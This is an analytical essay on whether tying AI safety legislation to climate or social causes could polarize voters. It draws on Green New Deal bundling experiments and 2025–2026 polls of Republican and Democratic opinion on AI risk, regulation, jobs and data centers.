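Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey, both Democrats, introduced the Green New Deal resolution in February 2019. It called for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions and federal investment in renewable energy, efficient buildings and public transportation. It also called for more jobs at a living wage, stronger protections for unions and funding for higher education. McConnell (2022), in *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, notes that the resolution gave priority to twelve vulnerable groups, including "depopulated rural communities."

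The plan came two decades after the parties divided over climate change, but it became famous so quickly that researchers could measure Republican opinion just before and just after it did.

*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of about 1,000 registered voters each, one in late 2018 and one of different voters the following spring. In the first survey, 82% had heard nothing about the plan, and 92% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* reports how Republican support then changed.

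| Republican voters | December 2018 | April 2019 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 75% | 64% | −11 |
| Conservatives | 57% | 32% | −25 |
| Follow Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% | −32 |
| Follow Fox News less often or never | 71% | 56% | −15 |

Democratic support for the Green New Deal hardly changed. Among Republicans, those who had heard the most about it liked it least. By April, only 4% of Republicans who had heard "a lot" about it were in favor, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*.

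Republican politicians tried to publicize the plan. AP's *Senate shuns Green New Deal amid claims of bad faith* (2019) reports that they forced a Senate vote on March 26 because they wanted a wedge issue for the 2020 elections. No senator voted yes. According to The Week's *3 Democrats join Republicans to vote down Green New Deal*, 57 voted no, and the other 43, all from the Democratic side, voted "present" in protest. In the week before the vote, Fox News ran more prime-time segments on the plan than CNN and MSNBC combined. The second survey began three days after the vote.

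Several things changed between December and April, so Republicans' rejection of the plan can't be attributed simply to its combining so many causes. The description in the first survey covered clean electricity, a better power grid, energy efficiency, research and job training, but left out health care and guaranteed jobs. Reynolds, in *Poll*, reported at the time that it also left out the politicians behind the plan, to avoid biasing the answers. The Republicans who approved in December therefore approved of a milder plan with no party attached. By April they had heard about the rest of the contents, about Ocasio-Cortez, and Fox News's coverage of both. Some of what they heard was false, such as the claim that the plan would abolish airplanes and steak.

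Fox News cannot account for all of the decline either, because support also fell by 15 points among Republicans who seldom or never followed it. Regular viewers may also pay more attention to politics, as the researchers acknowledged. Separating the effect of a bundle's contents from the effect of its reputation requires an experiment.

### The cost of a name

In the spring of 2021, McConnell asked 1,203 residents of rural counties in eleven western states to rate a policy that would cut greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure. One randomly chosen group read only that description. A second group also read that the policy was called the Green New Deal. A third read the name and a warning about drought, wildfire and heat waves in the West.

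On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive), Republicans gave the unnamed policy an average of 3.2 and the named one 2.4. Adjusting for respondents' other views, McConnell found that the name lowered support by 0.93 points among Republicans and 0.56 among people who leaned toward neither party or declined to say. The 0.29-point drop among Democrats could have been chance. The warning about local dangers did not reliably restore any of the lost support.

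Fewer than 1% of the people McConnell tried to reach completed the survey, so the effect might be larger or smaller among other rural westerners. The comparison between the groups is still fair, because people were randomly assigned the version they read. All three groups rated the same bundle of climate, jobs and infrastructure policies, so it was the reputation the name had picked up in two years of argument that reduced support. The people put off by the name belonged to one of the groups the resolution had promised to help.

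Something similar happened in Canada to the phrase "just transition," which refers to helping the workers and regions that lose out when a country gives up fossil fuels. Justin Trudeau's government announced a Just Transition Act in 2019 (Egler, Rhodes and Huddart, 2025, *Affective Climate Polarization and Public Support for Just Transition Policy Bundles*). By 2023 the premier of Alberta, the main oil province, was attacking "just transition" as a plan to eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. Parliament passed the law in 2024 as the Sustainable Jobs Act.

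AI safety advocates could therefore lose Republican support by sharing a brand with progressive causes, even if every measure under that brand were popular. They could reduce this risk by working with environmental groups on a particular bill without naming the alliance, though opponents might still give it a name.

Republicans attacked the Green New Deal mainly as expensive and socialist. Benegal and Green (2022), in *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal*, tested whether the argument about expense works. In March and April 2019 they showed 2,008 adults six climate policies, without mentioning the Green New Deal by name. Each policy came with an endorsement from one party, an objection from the other, and either no price or a low, medium or high one. Price made little difference for most of the policies, but support for a fund to help communities cope with extreme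 weather fell from 52% with no price to about 41% at the two higher prices. People mostly favored whatever their own party had endorsed.

Benegal and Green conclude that party matters more than cost. Their experiment is better evidence about cost than about party, because it never varied which party endorsed each policy. Democrats may have disliked the plan for nuclear power and carbon capture because Republicans had proposed it, or because it included nuclear power.

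### Which additions helped

The first large experiment on the contents of such a bundle gave evidence that bundling can win support. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, recruited 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019, a few months after the Senate vote. Each person saw three pairs of climate packages and chose one package from each pair. The packages varied at random in their economic program, social program, carbon tax design, cost to households, cost to the government, and sponsors' parties.

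Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment. Because the components vary independently, the researchers can calculate how much more often people choose a package when it includes a given measure, averaged over its other components. Bergquist and colleagues compared each measure with having no economic or social program.

| Measure added to the climate package | Effect on how often people chose it (points) | Effect among Republicans |
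|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear loss |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear loss |
| Unionized clean energy jobs | +10 | No clear loss |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear loss |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Loss |
| Government health insurance | +7 | Loss |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear loss |

All seven measures made the packages more popular overall. Most of the gain from the economic measures (the two kinds of job program and retraining) came from Democrats, but including these measures did not reduce Republican support. Government health insurance and free college did reduce it, though Democrats strongly favored both. Those two measures also appealed more to Black and Hispanic respondents than to white ones, and part of the case for the Green New Deal was that it would bring in people who had never thought of themselves as environmentalists.

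A second experiment with the same people varied the climate measures, and some of these divided the parties as much as any non-climate policy had. A requirement to close coal plants by 2030 raised support by nine points among Democrats and lowered it by about nine among Republicans. Ending the sale of gasoline cars lowered support in both parties. A campaign that keeps to its own cause can therefore still choose demands that split voters by party.

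Costs to households greatly reduced support. Compared with a package that added $10 to a family's monthly energy bill, one that added $35 lost 12 points, enough to cancel out the gain from the job guarantee, and one that added $55 lost 21. Government spending had smaller effects, which probably explains much of the difference from Benegal and Green's results, since most of the costs they tested fell on the government. Bergquist and colleagues also found that Republicans preferred packages with sponsors from both parties to packages with only Democratic sponsors, while Democrats had no preference.

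The 12-point gain means that a job guarantee makes one climate package more attractive than another, not that 12% more Americans would support the law. People had to choose between two climate packages, so even a Republican who opposed every climate law had to pick one, and might pick the one with a job guarantee as the lesser evil.

### Which additions hurt

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, asked people directly whether they would support each bundle. They surveyed 2,521 American adults in late summer 2021, with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and randomly assigned them to five groups. All five groups rated the same four climate policies: a carbon tax that returned the money to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy, and a requirement that 80% of electricity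 be carbon-free by 2030.

One group saw these policies alone. The others saw each policy paired with a measure of a particular kind:

- **Social justice:** a commission to monitor the effects on marginalized communities, a commission to monitor the effects on women and racial minorities, or a rule reserving a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for businesses they own.
- **Economic redistribution:** higher taxes on households making over $400,000, monthly cash payments to citizens, a public health insurance option, or help for unions along with unionized clean energy jobs.
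- **Infrastructure:** better roads, bridges and railways.
- **Deregulation:** a pause on new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Marshall and colleagues didn't mention parties, so that people would react to the measures themselves. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The liberal and conservative columns leave out people who described themselves as only "somewhat" liberal or conservative, but the last column includes everyone.

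| Climate policies paired with | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap | Change in overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 | |
| Social justice | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Infrastructure | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| A pause on EPA rules | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

None of the additions raised support. The social justice measures lowered it among conservatives and did not raise it among liberals. Overall, they lowered support by 0.05, which is equivalent to about 15 in every 100 people moving one step down the four-point scale, for example from "slightly support" to "slightly oppose." Economic redistribution had no detectable effect in either group.

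The evidence that social justice measures widened the gap between liberals and conservatives is weaker than the evidence that they reduced support. If the measures had no effect on the gap, a difference as large as the one in the table would turn up by chance about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want a figure below 5%. Each liberal or conservative average in the table comes from only about 100 to 135 people. Marshall and colleagues sorted people mainly by ideology, but they found similar results when they used party instead.

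Adding a pause on EPA rules halved the gap in support between liberals and conservatives, but only because liberals became much less supportive. Conservative support barely changed. Liberals reacted to an addition they disliked much as conservatives did. This should concern anyone who hopes to balance an AI bill by adding something for conservatives.

### Why the results differ

The results of these two experiments differ partly because participants answered different questions. People who must choose between two packages can favor one for a measure they like but can't reject both, while people who rate a single package can reject it because of one component they dislike.

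Support also depends on the specific measure, which broad labels such as "economic" or "social" can obscure. Bergquist and colleagues found that Republicans tolerated a job guarantee but disliked government health insurance. Marshall and colleagues put a public health insurance option and union jobs in the same category and averaged the results, so their finding that redistribution made no difference could reflect a popular measure and an unpopular one canceling each other out. They say their estimates lean in the same direction as the earlier study's, with a small gain among liberals, and call for more research on this type of bundle.

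Marshall and colleagues suggest that people also give more weight to what they dislike in a proposal than to what they like. Suppose a conservative voter likes a tax credit for solar panels about as much as she dislikes a commission on racial equity. Because the dislike counts for more, she opposes a bundle of the two, although she would have supported the tax credit alone. Adding the commission gives a liberal who already supports the tax credit little reason to support it more. On this account, a bundle does well when it contains nothing that a large group of voters strongly dislikes, and popular additions can't easily make up for an unpopular one. The experiment didn't test this directly, because participants weren't asked what they thought of the added measures by themselves.

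Support also depends on whether the addition is related to the harm that the main policy does. The best evidence for this is a working paper by Egler and colleagues, who surveyed 3,400 people in the spring of 2025. The respondents lived in smaller communities across western Canada, which produces nearly all of the country's oil and gas. They rated two carbon taxes and two mandates, one requiring companies to adopt clean technology and the other requiring some electricity to come from renewable sources. They rated the policies alone and with one of five kinds of help, such as free job training, energy rebates or better public transit.

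Almost every kind of help raised support for the taxes, but the same additions did little to raise support for the mandates and often lowered it. A carbon tax has an obvious cost, and help with that cost makes the tax seem fairer. The mandates were already popular, and their costs are harder to see. The rebate may even have drawn attention to those costs, since it was described as offsetting increases in the cost of living.

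Egler and colleagues found that these effects depended on how warmly respondents felt toward supporters of renewable energy and toward supporters of fossil fuels. Those with mixed or mild feelings changed their ratings most when a policy came with help. Those who strongly disliked supporters of renewable energy hardly changed theirs. Those who strongly disliked supporters of fossil fuels are normally the most reliable backers of climate policy, but they became less supportive of an industrial carbon tax when it came with any of the five kinds of help. The researchers suggest that these people saw the help as a reward for regions that had already profited from oil. They cite a Swedish experiment by Jagers, Martinsson and Matti in which compensation for a carbon tax also won support on the right and lost some on the left.

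An approaching Canadian election dominated by the carbon tax may have hardened opinions, and American voters may react differently. If the pattern carries over to AI, a safety bill would gain more support from an addition that makes up for some of the harm the bill causes than from one that serves a separate cause. For instance, a law that slowed the introduction of AI in hospitals might include money for the hospitals that have to wait. A renewable power requirement would not compensate anyone for harm caused by AI safety rules.

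Advocates can also change how they describe a policy without adding anything to it. In *Whose policy is it anyway?*, Diamond and Zhou (2022) showed 2,145 people messages about clean energy policies. The messages stressed either climate change or jobs and came from a business, environmental or labor group. Messages about jobs did best when they came from business or environmental groups. A message that worked with one party did not backfire with the other, and often worked there too. Republicans will evidently listen to an environmental group on some subjects, which makes it less likely that sharing a platform with one would by itself drive them away. However, these groups were describing a benefit of their own policy, not an unrelated cause.

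### Support and polarization are separate measurements

People who favor policy bundles tend to report the change in total support, while people who fear them tend to report the gap between left and right. The same bundle can raise total support and widen that gap, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose an electorate is 40% left, 20% center and 40% right, and support for a policy is 85% on the left, 60% in the center and 40% on the right. Total support is 0.4 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 62%, and the gap between left and right is 45 points.

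Bundle A adds a measure that the left likes and nobody else minds, so it gains 10 points on the left. Bundle B adds a measure that gains 3 points on the left and loses 12 on the right. Bundle C adds a concession to the right that loses 15 points on the left and wins no new supporters.

| | Left | Center | Right | Total support | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 85% | 60% | 40% | 62% | 45 |
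| Bundle A | 95% | 60% | 40% | 66% | 55 |
| Bundle B | 88% | 60% | 28% | 58.4% | 60 |
| Bundle C | 70% | 60% | 40% | 56% | 30 |

Bundle A is more popular than the original policy but also more polarizing, which resembles what Bergquist and colleagues found for job programs. Bundle B is less popular and more polarizing, like the social justice measures in Marshall and colleagues' experiment. Bundle C resembles the pause on EPA rules. It has the smallest partisan gap, so a campaign that judged itself only by that gap would choose the least popular of the four policies.

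National support can also be a misleading guide to Senate votes, because senators answer to their own states. In a hypothetical state that is 20% left, 20% center and 60% right, the policy alone would have 53% support. Bundle A would raise this to 55%, but Bundle B would lower it to 46.4%. Each point lost on the right there takes three points gained on the left to replace, because the right is three times as large. A bundle can therefore gain support nationally and still lose a bill the votes of Republican senators, whose states contain more of the people it puts off. If the bill only has to pass in California, the bundle helps, because the left is larger there.

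Surveys of voters don't capture legislators' own reasons for combining measures. Marshall and colleagues point out that legislators often do it to win particular members' votes, as Democrats did when they added provisions for oil and gas producers to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to get Senator Joe Manchin's support. A bundle that slightly annoys the public can still pass if it wins over the last senator needed.

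### An experiment for AI safety

These experiments all concern energy and climate policy, which most Americans already associated with the Democrats. Republicans who saw a carbon tax paired with a minimum wage in 2019 or 2021 therefore learned little about which party supported the tax, but Republicans may learn a great deal from seeing a licensing rule for AI paired with a carbon tax. So a tie could harm AI safety more than it harmed climate policy. It could also do less harm, if people see AI as a separate subject and ignore the addition. We can't tell from the climate results which is more likely, and Marshall and colleagues call for tests of bundling outside climate policy.

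A good test would take one AI safety measure, such as a license for companies that build the most powerful models, and randomly assign people to see different versions of it. Some would see the license alone. Others would see it with a renewable power requirement for data centers, with payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI, or with checks for racial bias in AI systems. One group should see it with tighter controls on selling chips to China, to find out whether a conservative addition gains Republican support or only loses Democratic support. Another should see it with something popular and uncontroversial, such as road repairs, to check whether people dislike longer bills in general.

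The experiment should vary the sponsors separately from the content, showing each version with Democratic sponsors, Republican sponsors, both or none. Benegal and Green's study did not do this. If Republicans turn against the renewable power version even when they see no sponsor, the content is putting them off. If they object only when Democrats sponsor it, a Republican cosponsor might solve the problem. Another group could read about the license alone, proposed by an organization that also campaigns on climate change.

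After people rate the bundle, the survey should also ask them to rate the license by itself and estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If Republicans still support the license by itself, the bundle has done no lasting damage, because campaigners can split an unpopular bill in two. Campbell and Kay's work on solution aversion raises the more serious possibility that the bundle would make Republicans begin to doubt the danger.

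Such an experiment would need about 1,560 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in Republican support from 50% to 45%, by the usual statistical standard. With the same number of Democrats, the six basic versions would require nearly 19,000 people, before any variation in sponsors. Detecting a five-point change in the partisan gap as reliably would take about twice as many, because the gap combines the uncertainty in both parties' answers. This is expensive but possible, since Page and Ruebeck's experiments on climate recruitment had 20,000 participants.

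Some participants should also read an attack on the bill, written in the style of a hostile television program, and answer again a few weeks later. Most Republicans supported the Green New Deal in a survey that used a neutral description, and their support collapsed only after the plan's opponents had described it too.

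## How far apart are Republicans and Democrats on AI risk?

Some polling suggests that worry about AI is bipartisan, but another poll found a partisan gap in how serious people consider the risks. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI was for society, 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats called it at least somewhat risky, and the researchers described AI as "a relatively nonpartisan issue." YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks "very serious."

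Both results can be right. Anyone with a few doubts about AI can call it somewhat risky, so asking whether AI is risky hides differences in how strongly people feel. Some pollsters also ask about general unease, while others ask about extinction or loss of control, support for government rules, or trust in one party to handle AI. AI safety advocates mainly need people to take the danger seriously and support rules.

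ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about several of these subjects in one poll from October 9 to 13, 2026, though they put some questions to only half the sample. The figures below come from ABC's report on the poll, which The Pulse of NH carried as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
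|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |

The same pollsters, in the same week, found gaps of anywhere from 13 to 30 points.

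### General unease has changed sides

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest record of general unease about AI. Since 2021, it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

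| Year | Democrats | Republicans | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats, by 7 |

For years, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats. The claim that concern is bipartisan best fits June 2025, when Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults and found the two parties equally concerned (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). A year later, Democrats were the more concerned party for the first time.

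The seven-point gap between the parties is small, but they have moved 20 points relative to each other since 2023. Half of that shift came from Democrats becoming more concerned and half from Republicans becoming less concerned, which looks like the beginning of partisan sorting. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties did not change significantly. If committed partisans pick up party cues first, as research on climate opinion suggests, a new party division would first appear in these two groups.

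However, few Republicans have become enthusiastic about AI. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were mainly excited rose only from 9% to 10%, and the share equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%. Republicans are also slightly more concerned than in 2021. The decline in concern looks steep because it is measured from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, when Republican concern peaked.

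Republicans' trust in companies has fallen too. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 35% of Republicans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 41% a year earlier. They are still the most trusting political group, but their trust fell more than any other group's.

The gap was also small in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two survey rounds of about 1,300 adults each, with 1,241 people taking part in both. In February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. In June and July, 41% and 36% did. Changes of this size could easily be chance, so the survey shows no sign that the gap was growing in the first half of 2026.

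The ABC poll found a considerably wider gap, 16 points, on whether AI is bad for society. The answer options may explain some of the difference. About a third of each party told Annenberg that they expected good and bad effects in equal measure, but ABC's respondents had to choose between good and bad. People without a firm opinion may default to their party's view when they have to choose. Opinion may also have shifted between July and October, and these two polls can't show how much each factor contributed.

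### Fear of extinction or loss of control

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth," and 46% were concerned. Liberals and conservatives hardly differed then, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a large gap between them by September 2026.

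| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |

The whole 17-point gap comes from liberals becoming more worried. This is better news for AI safety than Pew's series, since conservatives are about as likely to fear extinction as they were three years earlier. But two readings could miss a rise and fall in between, and ideology does not match party exactly. YouGov also asked in March 2026 about the danger of any technology ending the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned.

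The gap on extinction can also depend on which answers are grouped together. From September 13 to 15, 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico and sorted them into left and right by their 2024 presidential vote. As Reynolds reported for the conservative outlet Blaze News, 17% of each side believed AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26% of the left and 17% of the right saw a significant risk, and 29% and 27% saw a moderate one. Adding those who saw a significant risk to the most alarmed group produces a nine-point gap, 43% to 34%, and adding those who saw a moderate risk widens it to 11 points. Reynolds stressed how closely the two sides agreed, but someone who wanted to show a division could cite the nine-point gap from the same survey.

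Republicans and Democrats seem less divided over loss of control, at least as a government priority. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. But this is easy to support, since even someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of escaping control can want the government to make sure it doesn't.

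The parties differed more about the speed of AI development, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans considered too fast. One Republican told the AP that she had "all the normal concerns" about AI but that its speed didn't really bother her (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

People can also fear for human survival without fearing that AI will escape human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which danger concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 73% may therefore be thinking of terrorists or foreign armies, and would want different laws from people who fear a system that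 nobody can shut down.

These worries are also not very important to most voters yet. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* from May 29 to June 3. Of those voters, 27% considered human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Opinions also seem fairly unsettled. Among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at only 0.64 between rounds. Some of that instability is survey noise, but the rest leaves room for party leaders to change minds.

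### Support for rules

Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but the share was 22 to 26 points higher among Democrats in polls by Annenberg and ABC. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose between the two rounds from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. In the ABC poll in October, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was not doing enough.

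These questions are partly about President Trump, whose administration runs the federal government. A Republican who wants stricter rules may hesitate to say the government has done too little, while a Democrat who has never thought about AI may be glad to say so. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults found a similar pattern. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (54% to 36%) and less likely to trust the European Union to do so (33% to 54%). More recently, CBS News found that most Democrats doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, some of the gap on regulation might close or reverse without anyone changing their mind about AI.

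Proposals can have very broad support when the poll question doesn't mention the current government's record. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% oppose it. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, at least roughly half of them must support the requirement, because even if the other 14% of the public were all Republicans, they would make up less than half of the party. Republican support is probably much higher than that.

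People are more evenly divided over a pause. In the Politico poll, 58% of the left wanted to pause AI development to reduce its risks, while 28% wanted it to continue unabated. The right was almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. The earlier model of out-group animosity suggests that a party in this position could still move either way.

Republicans and Democrats are further apart on international cooperation. In a Fox News (2026) survey of voters from May 15 to 18, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted to prioritize protecting the public interest. But about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The AP poll also found that Republicans put more weight than Democrats on competing with countries such as China. This division is a serious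 obstacle for advocates who want a treaty, and it exists even without tying AI safety to climate policy or social justice.

People in both parties also lack firm views about who should write the rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead. Only 15% of each party preferred the states, and 37% of Republicans were unsure.

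### Jobs and inequality

Republicans used to be more likely than Democrats to expect job losses from AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, the shares were 68% and 75%. As with worry about extinction, the current gap opened because the left became more worried.

Republicans and Democrats also agree on protecting workers. In the AP poll, similar shares of both parties made it a high priority, and in the ABC poll, majorities of both saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. The parties differ more on how bad the effects will be. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected a negative effect on employment. In the spring, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing their own job or hours to AI.

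The widest gap in the ABC table, 30 points, was on inequality. Americans have argued for decades over whether inequality is a problem, so a question about it may bring out partisan views that a question about jobs does not. A study by Clearer Thinking, which builds tools for better reasoning, found a similar but much weaker pattern. Political alignment did not predict people's overall concern about AI, but conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

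Protecting jobs would therefore be a more natural partner cause than reducing inequality for advocates who want to put off few Republicans. Although the parties agree that AI threatens jobs, they could still divide over remedies such as a tax on AI companies to pay displaced workers. The number of Republicans who see a high risk also matters, as well as the gap between the parties. More Republicans see a high risk of greater inequality (36%) than of human extinction (24%), so a campaign about extinction might reach fewer of them.

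### Neither party owns the issue

Voters seem to be divided by party on AI even though neither party yet has a reputation for handling it well. In the AP poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. In the ABC poll, Democrats had a somewhat larger lead, 26% to 19%, and 49% trusted neither party. In April the same pollsters had found the parties roughly even.

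The public looks much more committed to a party on AI when a poll leaves out the option of trusting neither. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats while 46% chose the Republicans. Among Republicans, 13% chose the Democrats.

In October, 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Among the roughly six in ten Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement, 80% approved, but the remaining Republicans were split, 49% to 50%. If Trump signaled a party position on AI, he would therefore be addressing Republicans who are already divided about his record on it.

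### What local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

Surveys of politicians are much rarer than surveys of voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two.

Democratic and Republican officials expected similar things from AI. Across both surveys, most officials expected it to increase surveillance and misinformation, and more of them expected it to reduce jobs in their area than to add them. The parties differed more over what governments should do. Democrats were more supportive of many measures, including higher corporate taxes, a stronger safety net and rules to ensure that AI systems were "safe, robust, and fair," though 72% of all officials supported those rules.

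Increased attention to AI after ChatGPT brought Democratic and Republican officials closer together on AI regulation in general. Support rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which cut the gap from 32 points to 16.

The similar expectations also suggest that solution aversion was weak. In 2022 most Republican officials did not endorse regulating AI, but they did not play down its effects much more than Democrats did. However, the survey dealt mostly with harms such as surveillance and job losses, and it did not test how officials respond when party leaders tell them those harms are invented. It is also more than three years old, and it is weak evidence about members of Congress, who face pressure from national donors and party leaders.

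### How both parties can agree while moving apart

Majorities in both parties can hold a view even as the gap between the parties grows. Support for action could be 100% in one party and 51% in the other, a gap of 49 points, and majorities of both would still want action.

The Republican majority in favor of regulation may be less useful to advocates seeking legislation than its size suggests. A Democratic senator takes little risk in voting for regulation if 80% of their voters favor it, but a Republican with 54% support has to worry about the other 46%, especially if those voters are the most conservative and the most likely to vote in a primary. That may be the case, since Pew found that conservative Republicans were the ones whose concern had fallen.

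Only answers to the same question over time can show whether the gap is growing, because combining different polls can produce a trend that never happened. In late July 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was "advancing too quickly." Two months later, the AP poll found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was "developing too quickly." Treating these results as a trend would suggest that the gap nearly doubled, from 12 points to 22, and it would be easy to attribute the increase to the warnings that Anthropic employees gave in September, or to Trump's description of such warnings as a "hoax."

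But YouGov surveyed 1,559 citizens from a panel that people sign up for, while AP-NORC surveyed adults from a panel built by random sampling. Pollsters may also define the parties differently. Pew includes independents who lean toward a party, and the Politico poll used past votes. Even in a perfectly random sample with 500 members of each party, the margin of error on the gap would be about six points, and pollsters' adjustments to their samples usually increase it. The gap on speed may have widened in those two months, but these polls can't establish that it did.

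Poll results on extinction from AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Depending on the poll, 27% of voters consider extinction from AI likely, 33% of adults see a high risk of it, and 73% are at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. In 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Because the wording differed, these figures don't show whether fear of extinction rose or fell over the following three years.

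All of these national surveys took place before the November midterms, in which AI was a campaign issue. After the election, Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research polled Connecticut, New York and New Jersey. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports that more than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats there were concerned about misleading political content made with AI. Fake videos can hurt candidates of either party, so this is weak evidence about partisan views on extinction risk or AI licensing. But it does show that most Republicans and Democrats in these states still shared at least one concern about AI after the campaign.

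### The gap on AI and the gap on climate

AI is still much less partisan than climate change. The most closely matched poll questions are about government action. In this year's Pew survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the government to do more about the climate, a gap of 56 points. In the ABC poll, the gap on whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI was 26 points. Most of the difference comes from Republicans, who were 23 points more likely to want more done about AI than about the climate. Democrats were seven points less likely.

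Republicans also take AI more seriously as a danger than climate change. Only 6% of them worry "a great deal" about climate change, according to Gallup, while 29% told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. The parties also differ less over AI's environmental impact than they usually do over climate. The University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC) found a 13-point gap between them in concern about that impact, the smallest for any industry it asked about (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*).

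The speed of the change is less reassuring. On Pew's question about concern over AI in daily life, the parties have moved 20 points relative to each other in three years, and Republican concern has fallen by ten points since 2023. On Gallup's question about whether global warming had begun, the parties took 11 years to move 30 points, and Republicans accounted for only six of those. But the share of conservatives who fear that AI will end humanity, which Pew's question doesn't measure, has stayed almost the same.

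## Do data centers and environmental harm unite or divide voters on AI?

Nobody has tested the effect of adding an environmental demand to an AI safety bill, but the fight over data centers comes close to such a test. Data centers hold the chips that train and run advanced AI, so people who want to slow AI down have a reason to care how many are built. The buildings also use power, water and land, which gives environmental groups and neighbors their own reasons to care.

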